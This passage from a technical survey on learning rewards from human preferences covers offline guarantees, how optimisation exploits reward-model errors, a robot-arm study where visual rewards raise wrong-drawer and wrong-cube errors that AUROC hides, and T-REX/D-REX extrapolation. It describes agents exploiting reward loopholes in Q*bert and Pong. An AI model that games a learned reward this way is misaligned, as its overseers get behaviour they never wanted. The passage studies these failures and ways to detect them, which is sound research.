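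- The target's cautious value is close to its true value, because the data cover the target and every remaining function must roughly agree about it.

Together, these put the chosen policy's true value at most slightly below the target's. Poor coverage of some other policy can only lower that policy's cautious value, making the agent less likely to choose it. A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward lacks this protection, and its bound in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) depends on the largest error over all actions it might choose. The paper's cautious alternative subtracts a penalty that grows as coverage of the policy gets worse.

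If the target is the reference distribution itself, the numerator of the coverage coefficient is zero. Then, as long as the true reward is among the functions the method keeps, the chosen policy is at least as good as the behaviour in the reference data, however few labels there are.

### Conditions behind the guarantee

The model must be able to represent the true reward, and the labels must follow the assumed preference model. Planning for the worst case does not correct for labellers who consistently prefer the wrong thing. It could have helped in the example of the spoon behind the head, because the correct reward also fits the labels and gives a low score for moving past the mouth.

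The bound can also require a very large number of labels. For the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 if the total rewards of trajectories span a range of 1, but about 22,000 if they span a range of 10. For the same permitted loss, the bound requires roughly 19 million times as many labels for the wider range. This is an upper limit on what the method needs, and real tasks may need far fewer labels, so the bound is useless for choosing a labelling budget.

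Step 3 is also hard to compute in general because it involves searching over policies and reward functions at once. Zhan and colleagues outline a practical version that trains the policy to raise its value, and trains the reward function to lower that value while still fitting the labels. A reward ensemble is a cruder substitute because its members can share an error. In 2025, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* described the theory of learning from fixed preference data as relatively limited and named ensuring enough caution as a main challenge.

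Caution can make the agent ignore a good policy that the data miss. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace and Schölkopf, 2024) addresses part of this problem by collecting new labels on trajectories simulated with a learned model of the environment. The algorithm is cautious about behaviour outside the data but optimistic when choosing which comparisons to request, so it requests labels for policies that might be best. The number of labels it needs still depends on how well the original data cover the best policy.

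### Covering every step is not enough

A dataset can contain every useful action and still leave the best trajectory undetermined. Suppose the table-cleaning arm wipes twice, gently or hard each time. In every labelled trajectory it wipes once each way, in either order. Consider two possible rewards:

| Trajectory | In the data? | Gentle wipes earn 1 | Hard wipes earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, hard | Yes | 1 | 1 |
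| Hard, gentle | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Gentle, gentle | No | 2 | 0 |
| Hard, hard | No | 0 | 2 |

The labelled trajectories always tie under both rewards, so the right reward cannot be identified from any number of labels. Whatever the arm does, its totals under the two rewards add up to 2, so it must lose at least 1 under one of them. Zhan and colleagues use this construction to prove that coverage of individual steps is not sufficient when people compare whole trajectories. If the arm received a numerical reward after each wipe, the same data would be enough to identify the right reward.

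Cautious planning can't remove this limit, because it comes from what the data contain. Comparing two gentle wipes with two hard ones would remove it, as would comparing shorter segments that each contain one wipe.

### Beyond the worst case

The negative theorems show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. A neural network might give C a low reward because C resembles other bad actions, even if C is unlabelled. The policy might also never find a mistake in the reward model, since real training searches imperfectly. We therefore can't use the theorems to predict how often training on a learned reward will fail.

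The harm from a given level of reward-model error can depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) discusses best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and chooses the one with the highest learned reward. The chosen answer beats a single fresh sample on that reward with probability n/(n+1), or 99.9% of the time at n = 1,000. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to the reward model's typical error times √n (about 32 at n = 1,000), apart from logarithmic factors. If the errors are instead independent draws from a normal distribution, the error on the chosen answer at n = 1,000 averages at most 3.2 times the typical error.

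Real errors can be more harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people often reward steps that usually lead to a goal as if those steps were goals themselves. In their simple example, confusing the two even slightly leads to very poor behaviour after optimisation. A labeller who likes to see the arm pick up the sponge could cause this kind of error, which would encourage the agent to pick up the sponge repeatedly instead of cleaning.

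Optimisation also selects for errors that arise by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, compares this to selective inference, in which analysts use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. If each of 1,000 rare bad actions independently had a 1% chance of outscoring the best action, at least one would do so 99.996% of the time. A neural network's errors are not independent, because similar actions tend to get similar scores, so the real figure could be much lower. Estimating it requires knowing how the errors are distributed over behaviour that the labels barely cover.

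## Robot manipulation: a visual reward that teaches success and error together

Theorems about worst-case errors show that a policy could exploit a reward model that looks accurate, but they don't show which errors a real policy will exploit. In *CRITICHACK*, an October preprint, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where those errors can be predicted. They trained simulated robot arms on rewards that score camera images, and used the simulator's record of every joint and object to see what the arms did. The arms got better at opening the correct drawer, but also opened the wrong one more often. Neither the reward model's accuracy nor the policy's success rate gave any warning of these mistakes.

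### What the two reward models learned from

Each reward model that Tien and colleagues fitted for robot arms covered one task and took joint angles and object positions as input. A *visual reward model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", so one model can score many tasks on many robots. Luo and colleagues mainly tested two of these, Robometer and RoboReward. Both are networks already trained on images and text, then trained further on robot videos. A reward model also has to recognise failures, but robotics datasets mostly contain successful demonstrations.

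Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, turned videos of successful robot tasks into examples of failure by changing only the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it was to clean the pot. They also cut videos short so that the task looked unfinished. They added real tests of robot policies that people had scored, which brought the training set to 45,072 examples with scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). On test videos that people had checked, the scores from their larger model, RoboReward-8B, were off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of the 22 models they compared.

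Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from videos of people. About 80% come from collections of expert demonstrations, and 13% from collections that mix successes and failures. From a successful demonstration, the model learns to predict progress that rises steadily from 0 to 1, and to recognise when the task is done. It's much harder to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, so Liang and colleagues use failures in comparisons instead. The model sees two videos and one instruction, and learns to predict which video carries out the instruction better. No person labels these pairs. A program creates them in three ways:

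1. It pairs a better and a worse attempt at the same task, and prefers the better one.
2. It pairs videos of two different tasks, and prefers the one that matches the instruction.
3. It reverses part of a successful video, and prefers the original.

The comparisons improved the model's scores in scenes outside its training data. Without them, the model's ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.31 with the correct ranking. The correlation rose to 0.54 with comparisons built from successful videos, and to 0.64 when Liang and colleagues added real failures. They warn that the data may still miss rare or subtle failures.

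Both models have been used to train real robots. RoboReward-8B raised a robot's success rate at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the rewards. On another task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while the smaller RoboReward model reached only 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute this gap to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, though Robometer also had a similar weakness.

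Lee and colleagues also report that more accurate reward models trained better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. Studies of language models have found a much weaker link. However, Lee and colleagues compared versions of one model at different stages of its training. They also counted only successes, and a policy can succeed more often while making a particular mistake more often.

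### Opening the wrong drawer

In the first task, the arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, Luo and colleagues count this as a *wrong-object failure*. They group all other failures together, and in most of these the arm makes little progress.

The starting policy had learned to imitate demonstrations. Each training run then gave it 5,040 attempts at the task, and the reward model scored eight camera frames from each attempt. Other runs used the true reward, which was how far the middle drawer was open at the end in the simulator. Luo and colleagues tested the trained policies in simulation on the same 512 random seeds. They also ran some policies on a physical arm, without further training, for 120 trials per reward.

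| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training with the true reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is well within the margin of error. This shows that the increase in wrong-object failures with Robometer wasn't just a result of the arm getting better at pulling drawers, which could happen with any reward.

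Robometer and the true reward each had only five training runs, but the results were consistent. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the Robometer runs and changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points in the runs with the true reward. Three more runs of each kind showed the same pattern. Both groups of policies ended up about equally far from the starting policy in KL divergence, so the Robometer policies' extra wrong-object failures were not caused by moving further from it. RoboReward-8B increased wrong-object failures in all three of its runs and raised success by less than Robometer did.

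The success rate also does not capture part of the damage, because an attempt counts as a success even if the arm opens both drawers. Across all eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success came from attempts where the arm also pulled the upper drawer out further. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points under the true reward.

Luo and colleagues traced how the result on each seed changed during Robometer training, using a second layout of the drawers and a different starting policy. Of the attempts that had first failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training therefore mostly taught an ineffective arm to pull a drawer, but did not reliably teach it which drawer to pull.

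On the physical arm, Robometer training nearly tripled the wrong-object failures, from 8.3% to 24.2%. The gap between the Robometer policies and those trained on the true reward is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. This is good evidence that the effect also occurs outside the simulator, although its size is uncertain. The rise in success on the physical arm, from 10.8% to 17.5%, could be due to chance.

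### Why the reward model looks accurate

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 trajectories, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were those involving the wrong object.

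The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Write S for successes, W for wrong-object failures and N for other failures. Then

$$A_{S,\text{all failures}}=\lambda\,A_{S,W}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{S,N}$$

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC between successes and other failures was 0.914, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 gives 0.850. Most of the test therefore consists of telling a success from an attempt in which the arm achieved little, which is easy.

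The formula also shows that the overall AUROC depends little on wrong-object failures. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success. In the second layout, Robometer did tend to score wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 between them. Wrong-object failures made up 13 of its 16 highest-scored trajectories there, but the overall AUROC was still 0.813.

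Luo and colleagues tested how Robometer's scores depend on the instruction by rescoring stored trajectories with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to about 0.01, so the score does depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", trajectories in which the arm had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those in which it had opened the top one, 0.75 compared with 0.60. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Both models detect that a drawer has opened but do not reliably use the word that says which drawer, which is another case of reward misidentification.

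Part of the reason may be how Robometer's training pairs are built. When a program pairs videos of two different tasks from a very large dataset, the videos will often show different scenes and movements, so the model can match the instruction to the right video without learning to tell apart the drawers in one cabinet.

### Which outcomes become more common

The success rate rises along with the error because training favours whatever scores better than the policy's usual behaviour. As with language models, the best policy under a KL penalty reweights each trajectory by exp(r/β), where r is its learned reward. Adding up the trajectories that lead to an outcome c gives its new share:

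$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

Here p₀(c) is the outcome's share under the starting policy π₀. The top of the fraction averages over trajectories with outcome c, and the bottom averages over all trajectories. When the penalty is strong, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Writing r̄ for the mean score of all trajectories and r̄_c for the mean score of those with outcome c, the formula becomes

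$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. A wrong-object failure can meet this condition even if it scores lower than a success, because the overall mean is low when most attempts achieve little. Earlier work identified the same condition for flattery in language models.

In the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all trajectories, which implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. The following table applies the first formula with β = 0.5, assuming that all trajectories with the same outcome had the same score. The last column gives the measured shares after Robometer training.

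| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × exp | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.141 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% | 48% |

The products add up to 2.08, and dividing each by this total gives the predicted shares. The close match is partly due to the choice of β, which nobody measured. But any β that would make successes more common would also make wrong-object failures more common at first, because both score far above 0.32.

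Luo and colleagues made a more careful calculation, using each trajectory's score and setting β so that the learned reward rose by as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because it can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already shows, while training can also produce new behaviour. For a reward that combined Robometer with a classifier trained on simulator labels, it predicted a 27.7-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 15.5 points.

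The formula should be more exact when the policy has only a few options. In another set of experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sequences of random numbers for the policy to turn into actions. These experiments covered both of their tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. Across 26 combinations of training run and test condition, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. But they again set β using the reward gain reached in training, so they could not have predicted the sizes of the changes beforehand.

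Wrong-object failures rose significantly in 11 of 29 combinations, including all five that used Robometer on the drawer task but none of the six that used LIV, a different visual reward, on the same task. According to the formula, they should stop increasing once other failures become rare. Given the mean scores in the table, a policy with 85% successes, 10% wrong-object failures and 5% other failures would have an overall mean of 0.614. Wrong-object failures would then score slightly below average, so further training would make them less common.

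If wrong-object failures get the highest scores, strong optimisation increases them at the expense of successes. In one selector run on the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer tracking the success rate would notice this ordinary overoptimisation. In the main experiments, the success rate kept rising, so the developer would have seen no reason to stop optimising.

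### Predicting the result for stacked cubes

The second task was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the red and near-red cubes, the arm usually still took the cube in the same position.

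If the arm learns to favour one position, it stacks whichever cube is there, so wrong stacks now replace correct ones. The formula applies within any set of trajectories that the policy trades against one another, so here we have to compare the mean score of wrong stacks with that of correct stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever of the two reddish cubes the arm had used.

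Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements, the one where the near-red decoy was always in the second position. The table shows Robometer's mean scores for the starting policy's trajectories and the share of wrong stacks before and after three training runs. For the last arrangement, the mean score for wrong stacks combines the figures for the two decoys.

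| Arrangement | Wrong stacks' score | Correct stacks' score | All trajectories' score | Wrong stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the true reward removed the wrong stacks, so the mistake was avoidable. In the other two arrangements, Robometer training removed the wrong stacks and raised success to at least 84%. Swapping two cubes was therefore enough to change whether the arm learned the task or the mistake from the same reward model.

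The third arrangement is the most demanding test. Robometer gave the blue decoy very low scores, and the policy chose the same position for both decoys. The first position scored better on average across the two, so Luo and colleagues predicted that the arm would learn to take the cube from there. Applying the formula to the near-red decoy alone would have predicted more wrong stacks, but wrong stacks disappeared with both decoys.

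These results also show that applying the rule takes judgement, because someone has to understand how the starting policy makes its choices before deciding what to compare. In all three stacking arrangements, wrong stacks scored above the average of all trajectories, so the comparison that worked for the drawers would have given two false alarms. The comparison used for stacking, between wrong-object failures and successes, would have missed the problem in the first drawer layout, where the failures scored 0.61 and the successes 0.64.

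### A check before training

The rule only needs trajectories from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test that a developer can run before any optimisation:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each trajectory as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every trajectory with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they compete with.

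In their experiments, the check took 120 to 512 trajectories, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can provide the labels, and for a physical robot, a person can label the trajectories by watching videos. When Luo and colleagues scored videos of the starting policy on the real arm, the average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. The check therefore also predicts the increase they saw on the real arm.

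The check was right in all nine studies in which they trained the full policy, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is encouraging, but the studies are not independent, because they cover only two tasks and three starting policies. Most also have only three training runs on the learned reward. The starting policies succeeded in only about a fifth of attempts, so it would be useful to test the check on policies that already succeed most of the time, where the average score to beat is much higher.

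The developer also has to know which mistake to look for. They can easily label wrong-object failures separately once they suspect that the reward model confuses the drawers. Failures caused by a mistake that nobody has thought of would be grouped with the rest, and the group's low average could hide their high scores. A simple check of the highest-scoring failures would find some of these mistakes, but not those too rare to appear in a few hundred trajectories.

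### Scoring the scene with the other objects put back

When the check rejects a reward, training for less time does not solve the problem. In the second drawer layout, a quarter of the way through Robometer training, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Both rose at every checkpoint in between, so stopping earlier would have meant fewer errors but also less improvement.

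It also doesn't help to subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" to cancel the credit for opening any drawer. The resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes even more often than the original score did, because Robometer gives successes a higher score when the instruction names the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames, puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the instruction names the middle drawer but the arm opened only the upper one, the new frames show all the drawers in their original positions, so the arm gets little credit. The middle drawer stays open in the new frames if the arm opened it. This method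 requires no labels or changes to the reward model.

On the starting policy's drawer trajectories, wrong-object failures now scored 0.19 on average, below the overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted that training would not increase wrong-object failures. They rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1, almost the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the ordinary Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

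Two further experiments show that the benefit comes from putting the objects back. When the program rendered the frames again without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. When it gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, the drawer policy's successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer slightly, so this rule withheld reward from nearly all the behaviour that the arm needed to learn.

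The repair works only where a program can reset objects and identify which ones the instruction names. These policies trained in simulation and then ran on a real robot, but training on the real robot would need another way to edit the images. The edited frames also don't show what the arm does to objects the instruction doesn't name. The share of attempts in which the arm pulled the upper drawer out further still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as with the true reward, because neither reward penalises it. If disturbing other objects matters, the reward needs a separate penalty for it.

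A more general solution would be a reward model that can tell the drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend also training it on videos in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. They did not train such a model, so nobody knows yet how many of these videos it would need, or whether learning to distinguish drawers would also help it with cubes.

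## HalfCheetah and ranked demonstrations: which trajectories make a good reward

Most of the faulty rewards described so far went wrong on behaviour that the reference trajectories hardly covered. More skilled trajectories don't always produce a better reward. In experiments with HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, new agents ran worse when their reward was learned from more skilled running. Other researchers have fitted rewards to poor running and trained agents that ran far better than any of the examples.

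### A more skilled agent and a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues distinguish two agents. The *sampler* trains while the reward is being learned and supplies the segments for labelling. The *relearner* later trains from scratch on the frozen reward, as in the Atari test by Ibarz and colleagues. The true reward in HalfCheetah is forward speed minus a penalty for forceful actions.

A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments, spread evenly over 50 rounds, and chose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

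Samplers that trained for longer earned more true reward, but relearners trained on the rewards learned with those samplers earned less. Choosing a setting by the sampler's performance alone would have selected the one that produced the worst learned reward.

McKinney and colleagues attribute this to which segments the labeller saw. In an example run with 8 million steps, the segments were concentrated in the high-reward range, while in a run with 1 million steps they were spread much more evenly. Suppose HalfCheetah needs 300,000 steps to get from flailing to a fast run (an invented figure). With a budget of 1 million steps, the sampler trains for 20,000 steps per round, so this period spans 15 rounds and gets 600 comparisons. With 8 million steps, each round lasts 160,000 steps, and the same period gets only about 75. A relearner begins by flailing, so it depends on those 75 comparisons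 to learn which slow, clumsy movements are better than others, and the many comparisons between fast runs don't help with that.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. A direct test would keep the sampler's training fixed and change only the mix of segments. HalfCheetah's true reward is also unusually simple, so the same cause may not explain the failures in Atari.

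A developer who only wants one agent for one environment could keep the sampler and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method has learned a policy from preferences rather than a reward. The difference matters if the developer later wants to train a new agent with a different network or a stronger algorithm. McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely test relearning.

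### Two grids and an ensemble

The effect of longer training did not appear in a simpler task, where an agent on a 10 × 10 grid starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching an adjacent corner. With more sampler training, both the sampler and the relearner improved and then levelled off. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps, but the relearners did not perform worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that such a small task makes partial failure unlikely, because the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward or never explores enough to learn a useful reward at all.

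Another grid shows a failure that does not depend on how long the sampler trains. The grid has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the true reward favours staying in the inner room. The sampler mostly stays there, so few labels cover the outer room. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing, because the network had given parts of the outer room spuriously high scores.

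When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so their scores did not reveal the difference in the relearners.

Averaging helps because networks trained on different resamplings of the labels tend to make different mistakes where they have no data. Suppose the outer room has 200 cells and each network's scores there are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The highest of 200 such scores averages about 13.7, which is more than a correct score of 10 in the inner room. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the expected highest score to 6.1, which is below 10, so the relearner stays inside. Real networks give neighbouring cells similar scores and can share mistakes, so the benefit is less certain than in this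 example. The HalfCheetah experiments used a single network, and an ensemble might have helped there too.

Relearning sometimes works well. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) tested it on two simulated walking robots. With rewards from PEBBLE, new agents did worse than, as well as, or better than the original agents, depending on the number of labels. When the reward network also encoded how the environment responds to actions, new agents closely matched or beat both the original agents and agents trained on the true reward.

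### Going beyond the best demonstration

An agent that imitates demonstrations rarely does much better than the demonstrator. *Inverse reinforcement learning* usually has the same limit, because it infers a reward under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour. If the demonstrator runs slowly, such a reward favours running slowly.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) uses a ranking instead. Its method, T-REX, fits a reward that scores better demonstrations higher. Suppose that three demonstrations show running at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and someone ranks the faster ones higher. A reward equal to the speed fits this ranking, and it gives a score of 10 to a speed of 10, which nobody demonstrated. An agent trained on this reward therefore has an incentive to run faster than all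 three demonstrations.

T-REX works in three steps:

1. Someone ranks a small set of demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A program cuts pairs of segments from them and prefers the segment that comes from the higher-ranked demonstration. A neural network then fits a reward with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
3. A new agent trains on the frozen reward, without any further labels.

The second step turns a few demonstrations into thousands of training pairs. Some labels are wrong because a poor run can contain a good moment, but with so many pairs, the errors partly average out.

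Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from an agent early in its training, saving its policy 100 times over 64,000 steps. They kept only the worst trajectories and ranked them by true reward. The table gives the distance each robot travelled, averaged over five training runs.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | Agent trained by T-REX | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
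| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The new agents in HalfCheetah and Hopper (a one-legged robot) went further than the best demonstration in every case. The quality of the demonstrations still mattered in HalfCheetah. The agent learned a faster crawl from the nine worst demonstrations, in which the robot crawled, and a nearly optimal way of running from the worst 24. In Hopper, nine very poor demonstrations worked almost as well as 18 better ones.

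The order in which an agent produced its demonstrations can replace a person's ranking. An agent usually improves as it trains, so this order contains much of the same information. When Brown and colleagues used it, HalfCheetah travelled 51.4, 54.9 and 154.7, about as far as with the correct ranking. In Hopper, T-REX still worked fairly well with up to about 15% of the pairs ranked wrongly.

### Making a ranking out of noise

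Many existing datasets have no ranking, or contain only demonstrations of similar quality. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) addresses this with D-REX, a method that generates worse trajectories for comparison. D-REX first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations. It then runs that policy at different noise levels ε, where ε is the probability of replacing each action with a random one. It ranks trajectories with less noise higher, and the rest of the method is the same as T-REX.

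The method relies on more noise producing worse behaviour. Suppose that the imitating policy picks the best action with probability β, and that there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. The expected share of actions that are not the best is then

$$1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$$

For β = 0.6, this is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. The calculation ignores how one mistake leads to another, but Brown and colleagues also tested two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and found that average performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

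In HalfCheetah, D-REX started from one demonstration with a true reward of 188. The policy that imitated it averaged −116, but the agent D-REX trained reached 973. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. In Hopper, the D-REX results varied widely, and an imitation method called GAIL did better, scoring 2,700 to D-REX's 2,072.

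### Why a ranking should help, and how far the theory goes

Comparisons with bad behaviour also provide information that perfect demonstrations can't. Suppose an expert always takes the best of three routes, and one of the other two is harmless while the other is terrible. A reward of 1 for the best route and 0 for the others explains everything the expert does. But if the best route closes, an agent with this reward has no reason to avoid the terrible one. A reward that fits a ranking of all three routes would score the harmless route above the terrible one.

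Brown and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would rule out 99% of them. Real comparisons are much less efficient because many rule out the same rewards. Tien and colleagues made their trajectories much as D-REX does and labelled every pair, but the rewards they learned were still wrong.

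The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees a better policy than the demonstrator's:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\text{demonstrations})>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy in true reward. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the new policy's average features are from those of the best policy, ε_max is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and errors of at most 0.01, the second term is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, discounted totals can reach 100, so the demonstrator would need to fall more than 2 short of the best policy if ε_Φ were zero.

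This condition explains what has to go right, but it offers little reassurance in practice because a developer can't check it beforehand. Labels on a few trajectories can't limit the largest error across all states, and that kind of error ruined the robot-arm policies. Also, ε_Φ can be small only if the new policy already behaves much like the best one in the features that matter.

### Where extrapolation fails

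T-REX and D-REX learn a reward from ranked demonstrations and extrapolate it beyond the best one. The learned reward for feeding also extrapolated, and it kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth. Extrapolation works in HalfCheetah because running faster is always better, apart from the penalty for forceful actions. It fails if the trend ends or reverses, or if the trend isn't clear from the ranking.

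Ant, a four-legged robot, is the clearest failure among the simulated robots, despite having more and better demonstrations. One of its 40 demonstrations travelled 54.6, but the new agent travelled only 7.3. On other trajectories, Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the true reward less closely than in HalfCheetah or Hopper.

In Atari, T-REX used 12 ranked demonstrations per game and beat the best of them in seven of eight games. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX also fell short of the best novice in Montezuma's Revenge (0 compared with 2,600) and Ms Pac-Man (551 compared with 1,360). These games involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims, so doing more of whatever distinguished the better demonstrations may not lead to a higher score.

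In Pong, the T-REX reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss, much like the endless volleys that Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected labels only early in training. The agent trained on this reward lost by 2 points on average, which was still better than the best demonstration, which lost by 6. The D-REX agent lost by 9.5 points, although its demonstrations had won by 3.7 on average.

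A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward is right, either. In Q\*bert, the reward learned by T-REX agreed poorly with the game score, but the agent scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. It scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no demonstration showed. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole in the same game. Both results look like successes because these experiments treat the game score as the true reward, but they are weak evidence that the learned reward captured how to play well.

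Poor rankings can also remove the benefit. Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations and took the majority choice from six answers per pair. These labels were 59% to 88% correct, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the labels were least accurate, it scored 587 with correct rankings and almost zero with the workers' rankings.

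*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that extra noise may not make behaviour steadily worse in more complex tasks, so D-REX could rank some trajectories in the wrong order. Its other objection is that both methods freeze the reward before the agent trains, and the agent may then reach states that the demonstrations never covered.

### Contrast along the learner's path

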